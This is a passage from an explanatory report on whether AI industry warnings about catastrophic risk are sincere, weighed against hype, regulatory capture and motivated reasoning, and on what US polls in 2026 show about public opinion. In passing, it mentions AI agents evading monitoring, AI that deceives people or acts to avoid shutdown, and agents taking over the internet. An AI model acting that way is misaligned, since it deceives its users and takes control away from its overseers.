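If the companies hoped that warnings would win them favourable rules through regulatory capture, they had gained little by early December. Trump rejected the September calls and said that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

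On 29 September, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord was a good outcome for a company that only wanted to avoid regulation, but it gave nothing to a company that wanted the government to burden its rivals.

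The calls also led to a lawsuit on 18 September, when four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the plaintiffs said the four companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, so subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs didn't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law.

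The lawsuit offers a more plausible account of self-interest than the usual talk of hype. Companies in an expensive race could all save money if they slowed down together and kept charging the same prices. But Amodei had raised the legal problem himself and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations, which would be unusual for someone setting up a secret cartel. Altman's reply was legally riskier, since he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. A court would have to decide whether public support for an essay counts as an agreement.

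A waiver looked unlikely in any case. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could use it to stifle competition. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, wrote that by late October AI leaders were becoming a serious political liability in Washington. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

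None of this proves that the companies were sincere, because a self-interested plan can fail. But a company that cared only about its political position would probably have changed its message after September. Amodei and Altman repeated theirs in November and asked for more.

### Hype and private fears

The marketing charge is that a frightening warning might attract customers and investors, because a product that could take over the world must be very capable. Karpf cites a report that Anthropic told investors its total possible market was $30 trillion, around a quarter of the world's annual economic output. Quartz wrote that an essay Amodei published in January read partly as "a positioning statement", but noted that he had called the trillions of dollars at stake a trap.

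Warnings can also help a company recruit. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because they admired one of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. Skilled researchers are scarce and extremely expensive, so a reputation for taking the danger seriously is worth a lot of money.

Insiders describe AI company staff as more worried in private than in public, the opposite of what would be expected if the warnings were mainly marketing. Jacob Coxon, who gave up shares when he left Anthropic in September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes both and adds that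 dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly "spooked" over several months of conversations. In November, Axios reported that many employees at the two companies thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely.

This is good evidence against pure marketing, but reporters hear from people who want to talk, and worried employees may want to talk more than contented ones. Coxon's remark also gives some support to the opposite accusation, because it means executives play down their fears. They seem to do so only to a limited extent, since Amodei's public version still includes a swarm of agents taking over the internet.

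Cal Newport, who doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, thinks commercial interest doesn't explain the behaviour of Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. Most customers don't need such agents, so he thinks the companies could stop developing them with almost no effect on projected revenue. He guesses that the companies continue because their leaders believe superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.

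Newport says he isn't certain, and he probably underestimates the financial incentive. Companies can't reach a $30 trillion market by selling programming assistants, and an agent that can work alone for days could replace much more paid labour than one that needs constant checking. But he is right that belief and profit can favour the same decision. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases and owns shares in the company building it has two reasons to continue.

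### Money in elections

Political donations are useful evidence because they cost more than an interview. In August 2025, a new political group called Leading the Future announced that it had more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. The group opposed separate state AI laws and wanted a single national approach. Meta set up its own political groups to resist state regulation. By contrast, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

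The industry is divided in its political spending, much as it is in its public statements. Anthropic's donation would make no sense if all AI companies wanted to escape regulation, and Brockman would have had little reason to fund Leading the Future if all the leading companies wanted rules to keep out competitors.

Brockman's case is the hardest to explain simply, because he later signed the memo with Altman that asked for limits on superintelligence. His donations and the memo are compatible with three explanations. He may have changed his mind after the events of 2026, or he may always have preferred national and international rules to fifty different state laws. A cynic would say that he could easily support a distant global limit while paying to defeat the rules most likely to pass.

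### Scepticism as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, considered whether companies might one day spread doubts about superintelligence to avoid regulation. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which is meant to improve understanding of a question, from politicised scepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose, although one remark can be both.

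Baum's main example was tobacco. From the 1950s, cigarette companies promoted the idea that scientists hadn't settled whether smoking causes cancer, so that governments would have no clear reason to act. They didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe. A tobacco executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Fossil fuel companies later did much the same with global warming, and Baum notes that ExxonMobil's publicity campaigns questioned findings that its own scientists had confirmed.

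He thought doubts about superintelligence could be even more effective. Many of the people best able to judge the danger work for the companies that would create it, as if tobacco farmers were also the leading cancer experts. The question is also very hard to settle by observation, so doubt could last a long time.

Baum found no organised campaign of this kind in 2018, but he saw hints of politicised scepticism, including among academics who wanted to protect their field's reputation after earlier hype. He cited a survey of 45 projects trying to build general intelligence, in which only two were dismissive of the risks. He also foresaw that companies might instead express concern to look responsible, as polluters do when they advertise concern for the environment.

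The comparison with tobacco fails in some important ways. Researchers could count how many smokers and non-smokers died of lung cancer, but there are no past losses of control over superintelligence to count. Someone who doubts an AI catastrophe in 2026 is therefore disagreeing with a forecast, not rejecting strong evidence as someone who doubted the link with cancer in 1970 was. Cigarette makers also didn't ask Congress to slow the development of their own product.

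Many sceptics also hold views that AI companies would have little reason to pay for. Gary Marcus, for example, thinks AI won't kill everyone, but he wants outside regulation and has called for a boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products.

Huang fits Baum's description better, because he both doubts the danger and opposes new rules, and his company profits from fast development. But the case against the tobacco companies rests on documents showing that they privately knew their public claims were false. Dina's contrast between Huang's advice in August and his 0% figure in September is much weaker evidence, since he may well believe both.

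### Motivated reasoning

Money can affect what people say without making them lie. In motivated reasoning, someone who wants a conclusion to be true looks harder for reasons to believe it and checks those reasons less carefully. Imagine an engineer who owns $5 million of shares in an AI company. A report that monitoring AI agents works well seems sensible to her, and she reads it once. When another report finds that the agents can evade monitoring, she spends an evening looking for flaws and finds two. Both flaws are real and she has said nothing false, but she would have found flaws in the first report too if she had looked.

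An experiment from the early 1990s shows how easily people's interests can bias their judgement. George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave students the same file from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, assigned each of them to one side, and paid them for correctly guessing what a judge would award. Students on the plaintiff's side guessed about $14,500 more on average than those on the defendant's side. In a later version, the gap was less than half as large when students learned which side they were on only after reading the file. AI staff are more like the students who knew their side before reading, because most of their evidence about the risk reaches them after they have joined a company.

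Besides leading people to dismiss a danger, motivated reasoning could lead them to conclude that it is real but that their own company should be the one to face it. Amodei makes a version of this argument. He thinks a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and judges that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. His argument may be correct, but he is badly placed to judge it because rejecting it would mean accepting that he should have spent the past six years doing something else.

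The evidence on whether pay biases AI staff is mostly indirect. If pay made them play down the danger, researchers in industry should be less worried than academics. But the two groups gave similar answers about existential risk in Grace's survey and, as Karanam reported, in the UCL survey. Industry researchers were only somewhat more likely to think that the public worries too much, a small difference given how much more they earn.

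Similar averages don't rule out bias. People who already worry about AI may be especially likely to join a company like Anthropic, and their existing worry could hide the effect of the money they earn there. Academics also have interests, including grants from technology companies and students who hope to work at those companies. Safety researchers would lose their subject if the danger turned out not to exist. A better test would be to follow the same people over time and check whether their estimates change after they join a company or their shares rise in value.

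### What to do with a suspected motive

Knowing that a speaker has a motive should change how much weight we give their word. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a serious loss of control at 10%. If company heads would issue warnings 90% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it wasn't, a warning should raise the reader's estimate to 25%. If the reader decides that company heads would warn 90% of the time in either case, because warnings are good for business, the estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall to zero.

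The same reasoning applies to Huang. If he would tell the public not to worry whatever the facts were, his reassurance is evidence of neither safety nor danger. A motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true, so readers who distrust both men still have to examine how agents behave, how well the safeguards work and whether Russell's argument holds.

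## What the public thinks

Most Americans are worried about AI, and few trust the people who run AI companies. Several organisations polled them in September 2026, in the weeks after company heads called for a slower pace. The results depend so heavily on wording that a headline figure means little without the exact question. The polls covered only the United States, so they don't show what people in China or Europe think.

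### The polls of September 2026

Politico's poll, the first to come out, was conducted online by the London firm Public First from 13 to 15 September and surveyed 2,064 adults. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. News reports rounded the total of 63% up to about two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). President Trump had played down such fears, but 60% of his 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters.

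CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow AI development but not stop it.

On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% "very concerned" and 35% "somewhat concerned". A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

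The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control.

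The Politico and AP-NORC polls had margins of error between two and three percentage points. These margins account only for chance in who was sampled, and a change in question wording can move a result by much more.

### How the wording changes the result

The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues.

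A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI among their top issues, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did list AI. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction listed AI, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did. If people had treated extinction as a practical forecast, like a flood warning for their own street, the difference should have been much larger.

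The title's "don't care" goes too far, because a voter can care about something that ranks third. Similarly, very few AI researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as their chief worry. Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain compares this with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that ending it was unpopular, but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans.

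Questions about the threat itself also produce a wide range of answers:

| What people answered | When (2026) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | September | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September | 63% |
| A "significant" risk of this, or "almost certain" | September | 37% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | May–June | 27% |
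| AI is one of my two top issues | May–June | 6% |

Wording doesn't explain all of these differences, since the last two rows come from registered voters and from before the break-ins of July. But the second and third rows come from the same people answering the same question, and the share falls from 63% to 37% when "moderate" answers are left out.

"Concerned" is the easiest of these answers to give, because someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction can reasonably be concerned about it. "Significant" doesn't specify a probability either. A researcher who put the chance at 5%, the median in Grace's 2023 survey, could honestly call that a significant risk. Politico's poll therefore doesn't show that the public is more pessimistic than researchers, and none of these percentages is a P(doom) for the average American.

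The format of the question also affects the answers. When Quinnipiac's interviewers asked "How concerned are you about AI" in March 2026, 80% said very or somewhat. About ten days later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to pick as many words as they liked from a list to describe how they felt about advances in AI. 47% chose "concerned" and 54% chose "cautious". Someone who is mildly uneasy will probably say "somewhat concerned" when an interviewer asks about concern, but may choose a gentler word from a list.

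Poll questions can also include a condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". A person who expects companies to install good safeguards could agree and still expect no harm.

Quinnipiac's figures give another reason to be careful with the 73%. In March, 38% of adults were very concerned about AI in general, including jobs and fake videos, and in September the same share were very concerned about human survival. Extinction is a specific and extreme threat, so it should worry fewer people than AI as a whole does. The figures probably match partly because the September warnings raised concern and partly because many people use such questions to express general unease.

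### What people are afraid of

Quinnipiac also asked in September which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Like the researchers in Grace's survey, the public worries more about misuse than about AI acting on its own.

More than a third of Americans may fear autonomous AI, since the question forced a choice and someone could be very afraid of both dangers. But 73% were concerned about survival, so at least 40% of adults must have had that concern without choosing autonomous agents as the greater danger. Some of them may have been thinking of terrorists with an obedient AI system rather than of a loss of control.

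"Human control" can also mean human oversight of ordinary decisions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten adults would let unsupervised AI make the final decision on matters such as who gets a job, a loan or parole. For each decision, 45% to 54% didn't want anyone to use AI at all. Eight in ten people told AP-NORC that the government should keep AI under human control, and some were surely thinking of cases like a bank letting software turn down a mortgage. The AP-NORC result shows broad support for the principle, but not how many people expect an AI system to resist being switched off.

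Job loss is a more familiar worry. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job, and imagined self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, which he said people relate to, so the two fears can evidently coexist.

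RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes a Pew survey in which 43% of Americans thought the increased use of AI would harm them personally, nearly 20 points more than thought they would benefit. RealClearPolling also mentions an Ipsos poll in which 63% said that products using AI made them nervous, and the same percentage expected to use AI tools more in future.

### Trust in the leaders of AI companies

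In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies: 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none. Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

A May poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov suggests some reasons. The pollsters asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four aims. 78% said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and the same share said they wanted to replace human workers. But 71% also said the companies wanted scientific and medical advances, and 68% said they wanted to make tasks easier. Most people, then, think the companies want to do useful things and to gain power by doing them, rather than that they are simply malicious.

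Distrust of these leaders hasn't led most people to dismiss their warnings as a sales trick. In Politico's poll, about half of adults thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If both polls describe the same public, at least 24% of Americans have little or no trust in AI leaders and still think their warnings are sincere. These views are consistent, because people can believe that a warning is sincere without trusting the person who gives it to handle the danger, especially if that person is paid to keep going.

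Politicians do little better. In the CBS News poll in May, 67% of adults thought that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. AP-NORC found that 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI. When it asked which party people trusted to handle AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

By contrast, almost everyone had picked a party in an April poll of 1,001 registered voters by Fox News (2026), with 51% saying the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans. The AP-NORC result suggests that many such voters have no real confidence in the party they pick.

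### What people want done

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Pollsters include a downside in questions like this because nearly everyone supports safety when it has no downside. But 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, so many people would have seen slower development as another benefit. Support might be lower if the stated downside were higher prices or a Chinese lead in AI.

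Even so, only a very large drop would turn 86% into a minority, and other pollsters found similar opinions with other questions. In the summer of 2026, 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say it had done too little, but 58% of them did.

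Support for stopping AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. Politico offered two positions: 48% chose the view that AI is already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, and 31% chose the view that they should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while another 47% wanted them to slow down. Many of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have preferred a slower pace if given that option, which fits the CBS News finding that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

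The parties differ more on policy than on the danger. Harris voters were 10 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk to humanity, but 14 points more likely to want a pause. Equal shares of both groups thought AI was almost certain to be able to destroy humanity. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call economic growth and competition with China highly important, which may explain why some of them acknowledge the risk but still want AI development to continue.

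### How opinion has changed

The best evidence of change in public opinion comes from questions that the same pollster has repeated, since comparing different pollsters' questions is a poor way to measure it. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, contains the earlier figures.

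| Quinnipiac release | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

Opinion became much more negative between April 2025 and March 2026, then hardly moved. The share expecting more good fell by only four points over that period, so most of the rise in pessimism may have come from people who previously had no opinion. The two-point fall since March is too small to distinguish from chance.

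The change was complete by March, so the break-ins of July 2026 and the warnings of September can't have caused it. Worries about work may have contributed. Between the first two polls, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

Annenberg's surveys are more informative about the months in between, because 1,241 people answered both in February–March and in June–July. Across the full samples, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Opposition to local data centres can therefore grow without people becoming more worried about AI itself. In March, the most common reasons opponents gave Quinnipiac were electricity costs and water use.

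Although the total was stable, many people changed their answers about AI's effect on the country, in directions that largely cancelled out. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean they lined up perfectly. This supports Jain's view that it is too soon to know what AI will mean politically.

In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), almost the same as the 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose "too fast", "about right" or "too slow". The combined share for "about right" and "too slow" was 14 points higher in the AP-NORC poll, so if opinion stayed the same, most of the unsure must have given one of those two answers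 when they had to choose.

None of these repeated questions is about extinction. Fear of it could have risen sharply in September without making anyone expect more harm in their daily life.

### Whether people worry because they know little

In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. If unfamiliarity caused the public's worries, we would expect the reverse. Those who felt they knew a great deal were also more likely to be very excited about AI (12% compared with 3%), so knowledge seems to go with stronger feelings of both kinds.

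These people rated their own knowledge, which is an unreliable measure. The Future of Life Institute instead tested adults on what AI can already do. Just under half correctly judged whether AI can deceive people, and fewer correctly judged whether it can act to avoid being shut down. Those with high scores were more likely than others to see the risks as good reasons not to build superhuman AI. The institute favors that conclusion and chose which abilities to ask about, so the result would be more convincing from a neutral pollster.

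People who use AI more seem to view it more favourably. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But people who dislike AI have a good reason not to use it, so this doesn't show that using it would change their minds. Even heavy users were no more likely to expect a positive effect (29%) than a negative one.

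Americans have also become more wary of AI as they have become more familiar with it. Rutgers found that the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in its latest survey. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that 70% of Americans now call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. It also reports that they are more likely than in past years to believe AI does more harm than good, and less likely to trust businesses to use it responsibly.

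### Why experts are more hopeful

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the persuasion tournament of 2022, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, and the institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey from April and May 2026:

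| Expectation for the next 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the US will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The experts were clearly more hopeful than the public, but they were just as gloomy about relationships. This suggests that they weren't just giving cheerful answers about a technology many of them work on.

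The public also expected AI to matter less than the experts did. The institute used a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who had also taken the panel's first survey in 2025, the experts' average forecast for AI by 2040 was 8.06 and the public's was 7.25. The experts as a whole gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10. Someone who expects AI to change the world as much as agriculture did has reason to expect larger benefits than other people do, and also to take larger dangers seriously.

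Experts can be hopeful about AI overall and still see a real chance of catastrophe. For example, an expert might think there is a 65% chance that AI makes life much better, a 25% chance that its good and bad effects roughly balance, and a 10% chance of a disaster that kills most people. This expert will probably tell a pollster that AI's overall effect will be positive, because that is the most likely outcome, but will say 10% if asked for the probability of a catastrophe. Many of the optimists in Grace's 2023 survey also saw a real chance of catastrophe.

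A truck driver who expects AI to take his job and fill his phone with fake videos might call its overall effect negative, even if he thought the idea of extinction was ridiculous. The 15-point gap between experts and the public is therefore a difference in how they expect AI to turn out on the whole, and a company would be wrong to cite it as evidence that experts aren't worried about losing control.

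## How experts' answers shape public discussion

Few people read surveys of AI researchers, and most learn what experts think from headlines, posts and short interviews. For an expert's answer to affect policy through public opinion, journalists have to report it, readers have to take it as a sign of what the field believes and become more or less concerned themselves, and politicians have to notice. The evidence on these steps is very uneven, with good experiments on how headlines about extinction affect people's worries but hardly any research on what the public thinks AI researchers believe.

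### A poll about dates

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had AAAI send an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, who are recognized for long records of important work in the field. The survey's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 fellows (41%) who replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% answered "never".

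Etzioni wrote up the poll for MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence too remote to worry about.

But Etzioni had asked the fellows only when they expected superintelligence, not whether they thought it was a threat. If two fellows both expected it in 2050, but one thought it would be perfectly safe and the other gave it a 30% chance of killing everyone, both would have chosen "in more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted both as unworried. Dafoe and Russell gave a real example in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell, who was worried, had taken the poll and chosen that answer himself. Bostrom, who was also worried, thought the dates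 in his own surveys of researchers were, if anything, too early.

Only the 20 fellows who answered "never" had ruled out the superintelligent AI that Bostrom was worried about. The other 60 expected it eventually. Russell and the political scientist Dafoe said the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

Surveys that did ask about harm produced different results. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". The survey was small, and an outcome can be bad on balance without threatening humanity's survival. In Grace's first survey, from the same year as Etzioni's poll, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

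Etzioni had a better case against the news coverage that had annoyed him. If a newspaper implies that machines are about to take over, a good answer is that none of 80 distinguished researchers expects superintelligence within ten years. Dafoe and Russell replied that neither Bostrom nor earlier worriers such as Turing and Wiener had ever called superintelligence imminent. In November 2016 Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also said that both sides wanted claims about risk to rest on data and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He didn't defend using predictions of when superintelligence will arrive to judge how dangerous it would be.

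BioEdge, a bioethics news site, repeated the faulty inference by presenting the poll as an answer to what AI experts think of Bostrom's predictions. By 2019 the original article had a milder headline, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", but this was still a claim about a threat. Nobody seems to have measured how many readers saw the original, how many saw the reply, or what either group concluded.

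### A few sceptics as the field

A 2015 blog post by the writer Ramez Naam, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, had already used Etzioni as a spokesman for AI researchers. Naam pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates weren't AI researchers, asked what "actual AI researchers" thought, and quoted Etzioni first. The question was reasonable, since knowing about physics or software doesn't make someone an authority on AI, but quotations from a few chosen researchers can't show what AI researchers in general think.

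Scott Alexander, the blogger who later challenged Pinker, responded with his own list in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He included only prominent researchers who had made several strong statements about superintelligence or its dangers. He also warned that duelling lists suggest a kind of controversy that he didn't think existed. Such lists are easy to make for almost any opinion. In a field of 10,000 people, a view that only 1% hold still has 100 supporters to list.

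National newspapers and leading journals have also treated concern about existential risk from AI as marginal. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how public debate handles extreme risks, gives two examples from 2023. A Nature editorial told people to stop talking about AI doomsday and described "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk as unconstructive. A week later, the Washington Post called the danger "purely hypothetical" and traced the idea to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture".

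It was defensible to call something that had never happened "hypothetical," but by then it was wrong to say that the people worried about it were on the "fringes." Grace's 2022 survey had already found the concern among mainstream researchers, and Hinton and Bengio had just signed the statement on extinction. A reader of either piece could reasonably have concluded that serious researchers didn't share the concern.

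### A resignation with 150 million views

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September 2026, after about four months there and three years in AI research altogether. He wrote in a thread on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he thought staff at OpenAI, where he had also worked, hadn't taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race" because they trusted nobody else to build superintelligence responsibly.

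Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he said the risk from present models was low but worried about what would follow if AI began to improve itself. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, agreed that developers believe their technology could cause extinction. Marks said researchers had methods to "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but no reliable way to align them.

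Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, rejected the warning at a conference that Thursday. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) quotes him as saying it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of predictions about mass unemployment and the end of humanity. He said Coxon's post had gathered every fear of data centres and change into "one well-written tweet".

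Michael also said he thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms, so his reply wasn't purely dismissive. But Coxon had blamed the danger on competition, describing companies that understood the risk and kept going because a rival might get there first. Michael's reported remarks don't explain why the free market would slow that race. He was also in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had demanded safeguards on military use, which the Pentagon had refused, and Michael wanted software that the military could use for all lawful purposes "in an unconstrained way". He was therefore hardly a neutral judge of warnings from Anthropic's staff, though that doesn't make him wrong about extinction.

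Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with two of them:

| Who resigned | When | Company | Central complaint | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
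| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 150 million within days |

Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views as Leike's and 150 times as many as Sharma's. The number of people who saw the posts is less certain. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and someone who sees a post five times can add five views. Even so, repeat views couldn't plausibly explain such large differences between the posts' view counts.

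### Why this warning spread

One explanation is that people who still worked at Anthropic supported the claim. A company can portray someone who leaves as bitter or badly informed, but that is much harder to do with the head of its own alignment science team. However, current employees had also spoken up when OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic signed the open letter of July 2026, and nothing like this followed. Perhaps that was because the letter asked for tools to pace development, which is much less newsworthy than a claim about everyone dying.

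Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres, which gave the public a reason to distrust AI companies before Coxon said anything. By September, polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. In the first quarter of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion.

The timing of the earlier resignations doesn't fit this explanation very well. Several organisations that track public opinion found that it turned against data centres in February and March 2026. Sharma's resignation that February got about a sixth as many views as Leike's did in 2024, when there was hardly any public opposition to data centres. Annenberg's surveys also suggest that people can turn against data centres without becoming gloomier about AI. Anger about electricity bills may have made people more willing to share an attack on AI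 companies, but it probably didn't persuade them that AI could kill them.

The post's early spread may also have helped it spread further. In what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", people find a claim more plausible the more often they come across it, so they repeat it, and others come across it more often too. In a related process, an information cascade, people sensibly copy others instead of using their own judgement.

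An information cascade can rest on very little evidence. Suppose people start with no view on whether a danger is real, and each then has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time. The first two people both announce that the danger is real. The third person's hunch is that it isn't, but two hunches count for more than one, so the third person agrees with the others. Everyone afterwards is in the same position. A million people could end up agreeing because of two hunches, and if there were no danger, the first two people would both be wrong 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

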